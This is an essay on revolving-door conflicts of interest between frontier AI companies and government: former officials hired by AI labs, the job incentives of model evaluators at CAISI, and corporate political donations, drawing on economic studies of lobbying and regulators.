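The usual defence of conflicted advisers is that the people who understand a subject tend to work in it. If the government bars everyone with a financial tie, it may have to rely on people who know less. In 2007 Congress limited the number of conflict-of-interest waivers the FDA could grant for its drug committees, and in 2012 it removed the limit after complaints that the agency was struggling to fill seats.

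The problem is worse in frontier AI, where only a few companies have trained the most capable models. A former lab researcher who still owns shares may know better than anyone in government whether a safety test can miss a dangerous ability. Excluding her entirely would be a mistake, but officials can ask her about the test without also asking whether the model should be released, much as a court hears expert witnesses without putting them on the jury.

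Lurie found that removing the conflicted members would not have reversed a single vote. Their conflicts may therefore have done little harm, but the committees also didn't need their votes to reach the same results. The members may still have influenced those results by persuading colleagues during the discussion. Even so, defenders of conflicted advisers should show what a particular adviser knows that people without a stake do not.

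This defence is hard to apply to Sacks. He is an investor and former executive, and his knowledge of how start-ups raise money or respond to regulation is useful for economic policy, but it is not scarce technical knowledge about whether a model can find software flaws or help someone build a weapon. The same is true of much of PCAST. If the aim were expertise in frontier models, heads of research like those earlier presidents appointed would be a more natural choice than chief executives, who have larger stakes and usually know less about the tests.

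## Former officials who work for AI companies

OpenAI announced on 2 November 2026 that it had hired Dan Driscoll, who had left his post as Secretary of the Army two months earlier. Anthropic, Microsoft and the French lab Mistral have also taken on former ministers or officials. Most of these people no longer hold any public post, so their value to a company depends on what they took with them when they left government. It may include:

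- contacts, meaning people still in government who will take their calls;
- knowledge of procedure, such as which office drafts a decision and how late it can still change;
- expertise in a subject, such as military logistics or testing models for hacking skills.

Former officials can bring an AI company contacts, expertise and knowledge of procedure, and the difference between these matters for release decisions. Contacts can get one lab a hearing that its rivals don't get. Expertise can make a lab's models safer even if the former officials there never contact their old colleagues. A good lawyer could usually teach a lab about procedure, but much of the government's review of AI models is confidential, so former insiders may be the only people who can explain it.

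### What clients pay for

The same person usually offers all of these at once, so it is hard to tell what an employer is paying for. Economists have mostly studied this question by looking at lobbyists, because American law requires lobbying firms to report what their clients pay.

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied how lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator fared after that senator left office. These lobbyists lost a contact in the Senate, but their knowledge of policy did not change. The revenue they generated immediately fell by 24% and stayed down, with a larger drop if the senator had been powerful. In *“Revolving door” lobbyists* (2010), a column about the research, they put the typical loss at $177,000 a year and said it lasted for at least three years.

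The lobbyists' revenue dropped sharply when the senators they had worked for left office. Their income might have been shrinking anyway if less able aides worked for senators whose careers were already in decline, but a gradual decline would not explain a sudden drop. An early version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), also found the drop in a small group of cases where the senator left unexpectedly.

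If the $177,000 that a lobbyist loses when the senator leaves is 24% of annual revenue, the lobbyist brought in about $737,500 a year before the departure and still brings in about $560,500 after it.

The 24% is the price of one contact and probably understates the value of all of a lobbyist's contacts, since the lobbyist still knows other senators and many of their staff. It could also overstate the value of friendship, since a former aide knows which arguments persuaded the senator and which voters the senator worried about, and this knowledge loses its value on the same day as the friendship. The figure therefore doesn't show that clients pay 24% for contacts and 76% for expertise.

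Contacts with junior staff matter too. Joshua McCrain's *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections* (2018) matched lobbying reports to the employment histories of congressional staff and found that former staffers were worth more than other lobbyists mainly because of their ties to old coworkers. If the same is true of the agencies that review AI models, a former official may keep useful contacts among the testers and memo writers long after the leadership has changed.

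Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, studied almost the whole federal lobbying industry, about 37,000 people between 1999 and 2008. They could not see who talked to whom, so they treated a lobbyist's campaign donation to a politician as a sign of a connection. In the Congress of 2003–2004, a randomly chosen lobbyist had an 11.5% chance of working on every issue that a randomly chosen politician's committees dealt with. That chance was 2.9 percentage points higher, or about a quarter higher, if the lobbyist had donated to the politician.

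This alone could mean that health experts naturally get to know politicians who work on health. So Bertrand and colleagues looked at politicians who changed committees. When a politician moved from health to defence, the lobbyists connected to that politician became more likely to start lobbying on defence too. Lobbyists selling only their knowledge of health policy would have stayed with health.

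They also found some evidence that expertise matters. Politicians mostly dealt with lobbyists from their own party, but they were more willing to deal with one from the other party who specialised in an issue. Clients paid extra for both specialists and well-connected lobbyists, though the premium for connections was more consistent. Lobbyists tied to a party earned more when it was in power. Specialists did not earn more when Congress was busier with their issue, apparently because lobbyists without special knowledge began working on it too.

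A "specialist" here is someone who spent at least a quarter of their work on the same issue in every active year, so a lobbyist could qualify without any technical training. Even by this weak standard, lobbyists who had worked in the White House were about nine percentage points less likely to be specialists than otherwise similar lobbyists. Bertrand and colleagues also noted that large lobbying firms employed few people with technical backgrounds, even for work on biotechnology or nuclear energy.

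### Officials from the executive branch

Most of this research is about Congress, but the people who decide on model releases work in the executive branch. *A foot out the door* (Bolton and McCrain, 2023) traced more than 15,000 senior officials and political appointees who served under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Of those who left government, 692 (about 6.5%) registered as lobbyists. The share was about 19% at the Office of the US Trade Representative, whose decisions can be worth a great deal to particular companies.

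Officials with more experience and technical expertise were more likely to become lobbyists, and so were political appointees and people from the president's own offices. This suggests that lobbying firms want both knowledge and closeness to power. It also makes the studies of pay harder to interpret, because if firms recruit the most capable and best-connected officials, any difference between their fees and other lobbyists' fees partly reflects whom the firms chose.

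Clients also pay for help from former officials who are not registered as lobbyists. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023) is about former members of Congress and their senior staff who joined lobbying firms without registering, which is legal if they spend less than 20% of their time for a client on lobbying. Tom Daschle, a former leader of the Senate Democrats, joined the law firm Alston & Bird as a "policy advisor" in 2004 and did not register as a lobbyist until 2016. The firm's lobbying revenue rose from $2.6 million in 2004 to $6.6 million in 2005.

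On average, a lobbying firm's revenue rose by 10–20% when it hired someone who had worked in Congress but was not registered as a lobbyist. Unregistered recruits who had not worked in Congress brought no similar gain, so the increase did not come just from having more staff. It was about what a firm could expect from hiring a typical registered lobbyist. The study does not establish whether the former congressional staff were remarkably productive in less than a fifth of their time or whether many of them spent more time on lobbying than the rule allows without registering.

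D'Este and colleagues studied lobbying firms, not companies that hire former officials directly. The AI companies' recruits have titles such as "senior counselor" and "head of Strategic Futures", so studies of registered lobbyists would also miss any who have not registered. These titles do not show that the recruits lobby, but Daschle's case shows that a title reveals little about what someone does.

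### Fees and policy

A lobbyist's revenue measures what clients will pay, which can be very different from what the lobbyist achieves. Suppose one lab pays a former Commerce official $500,000 to argue for 14 days of government testing, and a rival pays another former official the same amount to argue for 30. The two have earned $1 million between them, but at least one client did not get what it wanted, and officials might have chosen the same period without either lobbyist. Clients may also pay for early warning of decisions, or because they overestimate their lobbyist's influence, a mistake the lobbyist has little reason to correct.

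A former official who works for an AI company could change a government decision with one phone call, without adding to any lobbying firm's revenue.

Dwidar and Thomas (2024), in *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, came closer to measuring results. They gathered 1,849 public comments that 50 interest groups sent to federal agencies between 2000 and 2016. They then used plagiarism-detection software to find phrases of at least six words that appeared in both a comment and the agency's final rule, and counted the words in those phrases. If former officials were especially good at influencing agencies, groups that employed more of them should have got more of their wording into the rules.

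Of the 749 lobbyists who worked for the groups Dwidar and Thomas studied, 418 had held federal jobs. Groups with a larger share of these lobbyists had no clear advantage. Dwidar and Thomas had expected the opposite and called the result "genuinely surprising". Hiring people who had worked in federal agencies made no clear difference either, but there were only 49 of them, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

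This is decent evidence that former officials do not win everywhere, but it is weaker evidence about release decisions. Dwidar and Thomas measured influence through public comments, a formal channel that model releases do not have. They point out that a former official may be most useful before an agency publishes its draft, when it consults selected outsiders in private. A group that has already got what it wants into the draft has less need to change it later. The method also misses cases where a group persuades an agency to drop a rule, because there is no final text to compare, although agencies formally withdrew fewer than 2% of the proposals. If a phone call persuaded officials to shorten a test or delay a rival's launch, there would likewise be no matching words to count.

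### Recruits to the AI companies

The table lists prominent former officials and ministers who have joined AI companies, and the main limit on each person's contacts with government. No public evidence shows that any of them changed a government decision about releasing a particular model.

| Person | Former post | Company role | Main limit on contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Driscoll | US Army secretary until September 2026 | Senior counselor at OpenAI | At least a year without contacting the Defense Department for OpenAI |
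| Dean Ball | White House adviser on AI until August 2025 | Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI since July 2026 | One-year ban on White House contacts, if his post was senior enough; now over |
| Paul Nakasone | NSA director until February 2024 | OpenAI board member since June 2024 | Temporary bans now over |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US AI Safety Institute until February 2025 | Works on socially beneficial uses of AI at Anthropic | Probably a permanent ban on matters with named companies that she handled |
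| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council official under Biden | Head of national security policy at Anthropic | One-year ban on White House contacts; now over |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term | Anthropic board member since February 2026 | Temporary bans now over |
| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister until July 2024 | Adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft since October 2025 | No lobbying of the British government until July 2026 |
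| Cédric O | French digital minister until May 2022 | Co-founder of and adviser to Mistral | Three years of limits on approaching former colleagues; now over |

**OpenAI.** Former Army Secretary Driscoll's Pentagon contacts may be less useful than his old position suggests. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, he left after widely reported clashes with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and two senior generals had left before him. Officials who owe their jobs to Hegseth may be reluctant to help Driscoll.

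Driscoll may be more useful to OpenAI abroad than at home. As Army secretary he travelled around Europe to broker talks on the war in Ukraine, and OpenAI says his new job focuses particularly on American allies. The American bans on contacting a former agency do not stop him from calling a European defence ministry. At home, the ban on contacting the Defense Department probably covers the NSA, which is part of the department and designates covered frontier models. He can still advise OpenAI's staff on how to approach the NSA.

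Ball was a main author of the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026), his team at OpenAI studies the risks of frontier AI, its effect on jobs, and relations between labs and governments, and he reports to the company's chief strategy officer. The plan was general policy with no specific parties, so helping to write it would not permanently bar him from discussing it with the government. He started on 6 July 2026, after Trump had signed the June order and the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, so nothing he did as an OpenAI employee could have affected either event.

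The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) profiles Ball and credits him with drafting most of the plan. A sceptic might suspect that he wrote a plan friendly to AI companies in the hope of a job at one. But a company could also hire him because he already held views it liked, and the order of events doesn't show which explanation is right.

Nakasone knows the NSA better than anyone else on the list. He left more than two years before the June order gave its director a role in reviewing models. A former NSA director could help a board judge whether a model is dangerous or its security is too weak. He could probably also reach his successor by phone, and the temporary bans no longer prevent him from doing so.

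**Anthropic.** Kelly ran the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their major models. If she worked substantially on Anthropic's agreement, she is permanently barred from contacting the government about it on the company's behalf. She could still discuss a new model with former colleagues at CAISI. Senior officials are banned from contacting their old department for one year, but if that ban applied to her at the Commerce Department, it has ended. McCrain found that ties to coworkers were the most valuable kind in Congress. However, her job at Anthropic covers uses of AI in areas such as health and education, not government testing.

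Anthropic hired Kelly and Chhabra after their party had lost the White House. Bertrand and colleagues found that lobbyists tied to a party earn less when it is out of power, so the timing was poor if Anthropic wanted connections. The company may have hired the two for their knowledge, or to build contacts for the next Democratic administration.

Anthropic later added Liddell, a Republican, to its board. Within weeks the Trump administration designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in June it imposed export controls on Anthropic. Liddell's connections did not prevent either action, but outsiders do not know whether he tried to intervene or whether Anthropic would have fared worse without him.

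The Revolving Door Project sees a pattern in such hiring, and its *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) calls the practice a tool for getting what the industry wants, "from lax regulations to lucrative contracts". The organisation also keeps a list, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026). The list can help identify people who might have influence, but a count of job changes can't show how often anyone used it. Anthropic fits Dardari's description poorly in one respect, because it supports more testing of frontier models than many of its competitors.

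**Rishi Sunak.** As prime minister, Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit and set up what is now Britain's AI Security Institute. He became a part-time adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft 15 months after leaving office. ACOBA, the watchdog on former ministers' jobs, recognised that people could see the Anthropic post as giving the company unfair access to government. It advised him not to lobby the British government for either company until two years after he left office, and not to use confidential information from his time as prime minister. Sunak said he would advise on strategy and world affairs, not British policy, and would give his pay to a charity he founded with his wife.

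Giving the money away removes a personal financial motive for Sunak, though it does not change what Anthropic receives. The lobbying restriction did more to address the concern about access, but it ended in July 2026, just as governments were becoming more involved in release decisions. There is no public evidence that Sunak has approached the institute about any model, before or after the restriction ended.

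**Cédric O.** O's case comes closest to a visible effect on policy. He was France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022 and helped found Mistral the following year. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 business leaders warned that the EU's draft AI Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. He objected in particular to binding rules for general-purpose models, the kind that Mistral builds.

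That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models follow codes of conduct instead of detailed legal duties, which was close to what O and Mistral wanted. The campaign won the French government's support but only partly succeeded, because the final law kept binding duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful.

It is hard to say how much O contributed. France had an obvious reason to protect Mistral, its best hope of competing with American labs, and Germany had a promising AI company of its own. France's ethics authority had restricted O from approaching former government colleagues for three years, and he denied breaking those limits. But the government appointed him to a committee advising it on generative AI in September 2023, which gave him an official way to make his case. Showing that he changed France's position would require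 evidence that ministers leaned towards strict rules before hearing from him, or that they adopted arguments only he had made.

### The case for hiring them

OpenAI's stated reasons for hiring Driscoll are mostly about his knowledge. The company says that he will help its staff understand what national security institutions need, and that he has experience of the army, government and business. Driscoll did not comment to Rogelberg's magazine, but he said in OpenAI's press release that AI could help allied governments by "cutting through paperwork" and making sense of more information.

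Gwanhoo Lee, a professor of information technology at American University, gave Rogelberg a more commercial explanation. He saw the appointment as part of a trend of OpenAI hiring important officials to strengthen its relationship with the government and its business with agencies. Both explanations can be true, because a supplier that understands its customer is likely to sell more.

Some of this hiring also benefits the public. A former government tester who joins a lab can tell its engineers which dangerous abilities their tests miss. A former intelligence official may take the theft of a model more seriously than a founder who has never dealt with spies.

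Neither benefit requires the recruit to contact former colleagues about a pending decision. A company that hires someone for their expertise would lose little by promising that the person will not discuss its model releases with government. The main loss would be the person's help in explaining technical results, but the company could explain these in writing, so that the government's testers can check the explanation and keep it on file.

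## Serving officials with past or future jobs at AI companies

An official who hopes to work for an AI company may start to treat it differently long before leaving government. Suppose an evaluator at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, finds that a new model can write working attack code, but only after many attempts. She can run more tests or report the result as a minor concern. If she wants a job at the lab that built the model, that hope could plausibly lead her to do either.

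An official who hopes to work for an AI lab might go easy on it. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Job Rating Game* (2019), Elisabeth Kempf quotes the former congressman Barney Frank, who thought it contrary to human nature to criticise a company and then hope that it hires you. The official might instead be tough, because a lab might want someone who can find faults that its own staff missed. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014), deHaan, Koh and colleagues argue that this depends on why companies hire officials. Officials who expect a company to hire them for their expertise have a reason to build it up and show it off, while those who expect to be hired for their influence over old colleagues have a reason not to make enemies.

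### Evidence of leniency

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that some of those examiners later joined. These firms file applications for inventors and pay much better than the government. Examiners granted applications from their future employers 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often than applications from other firms. The average grant rate was 63%. The lower figure comes from the strictest comparison, which accounts for some examiners being generous to everyone and some firms filing better applications.

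Several findings count against the explanation that examiners joined firms whose applications had impressed them. Examiners who later left for a firm were also generous to other firms in the same postcode, where they may have been looking for work, and they favoured future employers more in years when firms were hiring. They also favoured firms near their old universities, where many of them later found jobs, while examiners who stayed at the office did not. They could not easily pick good applications from firms they liked, because the office assigns applications within each specialist group more or less at random. The patents they granted to future employers later received 21–27% fewer citations from other patents, which suggests that the inventions were weaker.

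Credit analysts, who rate how likely borrowers are to repay, sometimes leave to work for a company they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before switching jobs, but showed no sign of inflating other companies' ratings. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, the effect was modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Credit analysts work for private agencies, so this is also weaker evidence about how government officials behave.

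### Evidence of toughness

deHaan and colleagues found something close to the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American laws on company accounts and share trading. They traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them left for private law firms. To measure toughness, the researchers looked at the damages collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally.

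In cases that involved damages, lawyers who left for private firms won larger sums, but they were no tougher on the other two measures, criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive. The pattern was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Lawyers who joined a firm three-quarters of the way up the range for such work won damages 28% higher than those who joined a firm in the middle. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include a charge against the chief executive. But lawyers based in Washington, who had easier access to senior officials, were weaker on some measures, as were those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. Both results are what one would expect if some firms were hiring lawyers for their contacts.

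The study covers only cases that the SEC filed. A lawyer who persuaded colleagues to drop an investigation would not appear in it.

Evidence on bank supervisors supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American banking regulators. More supervisors moved to the private sector when regulators were being strict, the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. Lucca and colleagues suggest that supervisors gain from learning complicated rules because banks will later pay for that knowledge. If so, the danger is that supervisors favour needlessly complex rules rather than weak ones.

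They call their test "admittedly naïve to some extent". Banks in trouble with regulators need more staff who understand regulation, so they might hire more supervisors regardless of how strict those supervisors had been. The CVs do not record how anyone treated a future employer.

An official could also be tough in general but lenient to one company. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that the SEC result does not cover how lawyers treated particular defendants, so it does not rule this out. Kempf found a similar mixture at the rating agency Moody's. Analysts who later left were more accurate overall, but ProMarket reports that their ratings of future employers became less accurate in their last year. By contrast, patent examiners who later joined law firms were about 4.5 percentage points more generous even to firms that did not hire them.

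### Salaries just below the limit

Officials seem to care about protecting their chances of working in the private sector. The one-year ban on contacting a former agency applies only to officials whose salary reaches a threshold. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, examined payroll data on 22 million federal employees and found an unusual number of salaries just below that threshold. They interpret this as a deliberate effort to protect private-sector opportunities. The effect was concentrated in agencies with broad regulatory powers.

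A 2007 law barred former congressional staffers who had earned at least 75% of a member's salary from lobbying their old employers for a year after leaving. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that staffers then tended to keep their pay below that level.

Giving up part of a salary to avoid a lobbying ban is good evidence that people value their later careers, but it does not show that they did favours for anyone while in office. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also estimated that removing all the restrictions would increase leniency by almost 3% and cut companies' compliance costs by about $340 million a year, according to *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of the research by the business school Drexel LeBow. They estimated that tightening the restrictions would reduce the supply of government workers by only 0.14%. These projections cover the whole federal workforce, but a small testing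 centre that needs rare skills could lose a much larger share of its candidates.

### Why the results differ

Patent examiners have a lot of freedom. A supervisor must approve a junior examiner's decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a "rubber stamp", because supervisors are busy and sending work back slows their teams down. Hardly anyone outside the office notices a well-reasoned rejection, apart from the law firm that filed the application. By contrast, SEC lawyers work in front of judges and opposing lawyers, who can see how good they are at their jobs. A firm that defends companies against the SEC may even benefit from tough enforcement, since worried companies need more legal advice, while a patent firm's clients mainly want patents.

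The number of possible employers matters too. A patent examiner who annoys one firm by rejecting its applications can still look for work at many others, so she risks little. Someone with only three or four possible employers has much more to lose by offending one, but those employers will also see more of her work and may come to respect it.

The prospect of a job can influence an official even if the company never promises one. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) points out that a bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower could expose. An official can come to hope for a job just by seeing whom the company has hired before. American conflict-of-interest law covers an official who is negotiating for a job, but not one who merely expects an offer.

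### People who test AI models

A model evaluator has some of the freedom that a patent examiner has. Two testers can get different results from the same model depending on how many attempts they allow, which tools they provide and how hard they work on the instructions. A low score may mean that the model is safe or that the tester gave up early. An evaluator might help a lab most by not running a test at all, as with the investigations that the SEC dropped.

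On the other hand, labs employ their own people to look for dangerous abilities, so an evaluator can improve her chances of being hired by finding one that they missed. This incentive would be stronger if CAISI still published its reports. The lab that built the model may learn who found a problem, but rival labs and universities probably won't. The lab she has inconvenienced may therefore be the only employer that knows how good she is.

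Higher pay in industry strengthens both the incentive to be lenient and the incentive to be tough. At the top of the ranges that Tabakovic and Wollmann give, a patent examiner earned about $104,000 and a newly qualified patent attorney $160,000. If doing a favour raised the examiner's chance of such a job by five percentage points, it would be worth about $2,800 a year to her on average. If a lab offered an evaluator $450,000 a year more than the government, the same five points would be worth $22,500. But the evaluator would gain just as much if she improved her chances by finding a serious flaw, so a large pay gap does not by itself make leniency more likely than toughness.

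Leniency would also be harder to detect than at the patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare an examiner's treatment of future employers with her treatment of everyone else. An evaluator who might work for any of the main labs has a reason to please all of them, so there is no neutral group for comparison. A few dozen models a year would also be far too few for their method.

People move between the labs and the testing institutes. Paul Christiano led a team at OpenAI before he became head of AI safety at the American institute, and Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the British one. Elizabeth Kelly ran the American institute before she joined Anthropic. These are senior people whose moves attracted attention, so their cases are weak evidence of how often ordinary testers move.

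Researchers could collect CVs as Lucca and colleagues did, count how many testers leave each year, and record which labs they join. To learn whether a future job affected anyone's work, they would also need to know which models each person had tested, what the person had recommended and when job talks began. The institutes could supply the first two without publishing anything dangerous about the models.

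### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct CAISI. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and, most recently, at Anthropic. Within days the department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

Accounts differ on what happened. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still going through the paperwork for new staff when the department picked Fall. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Washington Post reported that officials had asked Burns to resign. According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the Post said they did so after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. ABC News also describes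 a director "hired and then fired within days".

The accounts may differ partly because someone can start a job before finishing the paperwork. It is ordinary for a department to change its mind about a candidate, but if the White House removed the head of a testing centre because of his last employer, it was also signalling to everyone else there that their own past jobs may count against them.

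Fall resigned in July after about three months. Collins reported that nobody had given a reason (*Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026). A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). This may be true, but in April the department called Fall the "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, and Mitchell's report of the statement mentions no time limit.

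Fall left soon after the Commerce Department's dispute with Anthropic over export controls, which the department lifted after about two weeks. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". No public evidence connects the dispute with Fall's departure. Raman, a former engineering dean who had been at NIST for three weeks, became acting director as well. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still had none in November.

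### Conflict of interest or political loyalty

Burns had a real conflict of interest to manage. Federal ethics rules normally keep new officials out of matters involving a company that employed them in the past year, unless their agency gives permission. Anthropic had just built the model that worried the government most and was also in court with the government. A CAISI director who could not work on Anthropic's models for months would have missed a large part of the job. Officials could reasonably have preferred someone else for that reason alone.

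If that was their reason, there would probably have been some discussion of the usual remedies, such as selling shares, withdrawing from Anthropic's cases or getting a waiver. Neither Mitchell nor MeriTalk mentions them. Burns's time at OpenAI, which also sends models to CAISI, does not seem to have caused a problem, though an older job would matter less under the rules.

The administration was more relaxed about other people's ties to the industry. It gave David Sacks waivers for his investments and put Mark Zuckerberg on the president's science council. Reuters reported that, in the same month Burns lost his post, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios to help manage CAISI. Kratsios had been an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, but had left more than a year earlier.

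Anthropic, however, was a political opponent of the administration. During the company's dispute with the Pentagon, Trump had called it "Leftwing nut jobs" and told most agencies to stop using its products, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The government also gave Anthropic a supply-chain risk label that it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). If the Post's account is right, the White House probably treated Burns's old job more as a sign of disloyalty than as a conflict of interest. That conclusion is tentative because it depends on one newspaper's sources and on how the administration treated other people.

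There is also little evidence that past employment of this kind biases officials. deHaan and colleagues looked at SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and found no systematic difference in how their cases ended. The sample was small, at 195 lawyer-case pairs. A former Anthropic researcher might also feel more attached to the company than a lawyer does to an old firm, and might know exactly where its safety tests are weak.

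A political test would affect even evaluators who never plan to join a lab. Researchers who study revolving doors look at whether officials are thinking about their next job in industry, but a CAISI tester also has a government job to keep. She may worry that her superiors will see sympathy for Anthropic if she finds one of its models safe, and she may also worry about reporting a problem with a model from a lab that the White House likes. A company on good terms with the president could benefit from her caution without contacting anyone at CAISI.

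## Donors

AI companies can get on good terms with officials by giving money. American law requires campaigns and political committees to report most large donations, so donations are better documented than calls to officials. The records do not show what a donor got in return, which might be a meeting with an official, a change in a decision, or a friendlier set of people in office. There is much stronger evidence that money buys meetings than that it buys decisions.

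### Meetings

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, ran an experiment during a real lobbying campaign. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal political organisation, sought House support for a bill banning a chemical. It emailed the offices of 191 representatives from one party and asked each for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen of its local members. All of these visitors had donated to political campaigns, but the emails described them as "local campaign donors" to a random third of the offices and as "local constituents" to the rest.

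| Most senior person at the meeting | 127 offices told "constituents" | 64 offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were hardly more likely to get a meeting, but they met more senior people. The numbers are small, since 12.5% of 64 offices is only eight. The difference in meetings with senior staff is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference for members of Congress alone could be.

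The emails did not suggest that the visitors had donated to the representative they wanted to see, so the offices were probably not repaying a donation. They may have hoped to receive one, or to keep the visitors from funding an opponent. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that the word "donors" could also have made the group seem more committed to the bill.

The experiment provides little evidence about decisions. Only nine representatives signed on to the bill during the study, the same proportion of each of the two groups of offices, and the House never voted on it.

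Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent public records requests to local governments in five states and found no evidence that donors had an advantage. But governments are legally required to answer such requests, whereas a chief of staff can choose whom to meet, as, for the most part, can the few officials who deal with model releases. The businessman John Catsimatidis, who has given to both Donald Trump and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, explained in 2021 why people hold fundraisers: "When they call, they want their phone calls returned" (quoted by LittleSis).

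### Decisions

It is hard to tell whether donations change what officials do, because companies tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. Kellogg Insight (2017) quotes the economist Jörg Spenkuch on energy companies, which gave nearly $1 million to Trump's first campaign. Trump had supported the industry from the start of his candidacy, so he might have made the same decisions in office without the money.

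Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020), who summarised their paper *Quid Pro Quo?* for the Cato Institute, studied very close elections. Suppose one company gave to a candidate who won by a few votes, and another gave to a candidate who lost by a few votes. Chance largely decides such elections, so the companies should otherwise be similar. If politicians repay their donors, investors should expect the first company to do better, and its share price should rise relative to the second's.

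The share prices of the two groups moved almost identically in data covering nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies over more than three decades. A second test, which followed betting odds during Senate campaigns, produced nearly the same result. Fowler and colleagues could rule out an average benefit of more than 0.3% of a company's value.

For a company worth $500 billion, 0.3% is $1.5 billion, so a favour could be very valuable to an AI lab and still be too small for this method to detect. The donations were also mostly small, since a company's political action committee can give a candidate no more than $5,000 per election.

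Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, found the opposite using close special elections, which fill seats that fall vacant early. Companies that had backed the winners gained 1.7% to 6.8% in value relative to those that had backed the losers. Special elections are rare, though, and small samples more easily produce large effects by chance. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* also supports the null result, finding that share prices of companies that gave heavily did not noticeably move when regulators or courts changed the rules on giving. For ordinary corporate donations, the larger study by Fowler and colleagues seems the better guide.

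### Charity

Companies can also give to charities that politicians or regulators care about. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3% of the charitable giving by large American companies may be politically motivated, an amount about two and a half times what the companies' political action committees give. It also found that charities with a member of Congress on the board were four times more likely than similar charities to receive a grant.

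In a second study, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, looked at what the charities did afterwards. They matched corporate grants to the comments that companies and charities sent to federal agencies about proposed rules between 2003 and 2016. They found that:

- a charity was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company had given it money in the previous year;
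- the charity's comments were closer to the company's in the year after a grant than at other times;
- when a recent grantee had also commented, the agency's explanation of its final rule was closer to what the company had written.

The charities may have changed their opinions in return for donations. The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, which had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay and later called the evidence "unclear". But as ProMarket explains, a company may instead be helping a charity that already agrees with it to pay for commenting. A charity's comments were more similar to a company's just after a grant from that company than at other times, which makes this second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Even if no charity changes its mind, an agency that doesn't know about the grant will mistake an ally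 of the company for an independent commenter.

The three sets of findings are compatible. A donor who gets a meeting can supply arguments and drafts to officials who are already sympathetic, much as Hall and Deardorff described for lobbyists, and a grant can bring in others who argue for the same position. Neither has to involve an official trading a decision for a gift, or be worth enough to move a share price. Donors with opposing interests may also get meetings, and their influence may cancel out.

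### AI money in the 2026 elections

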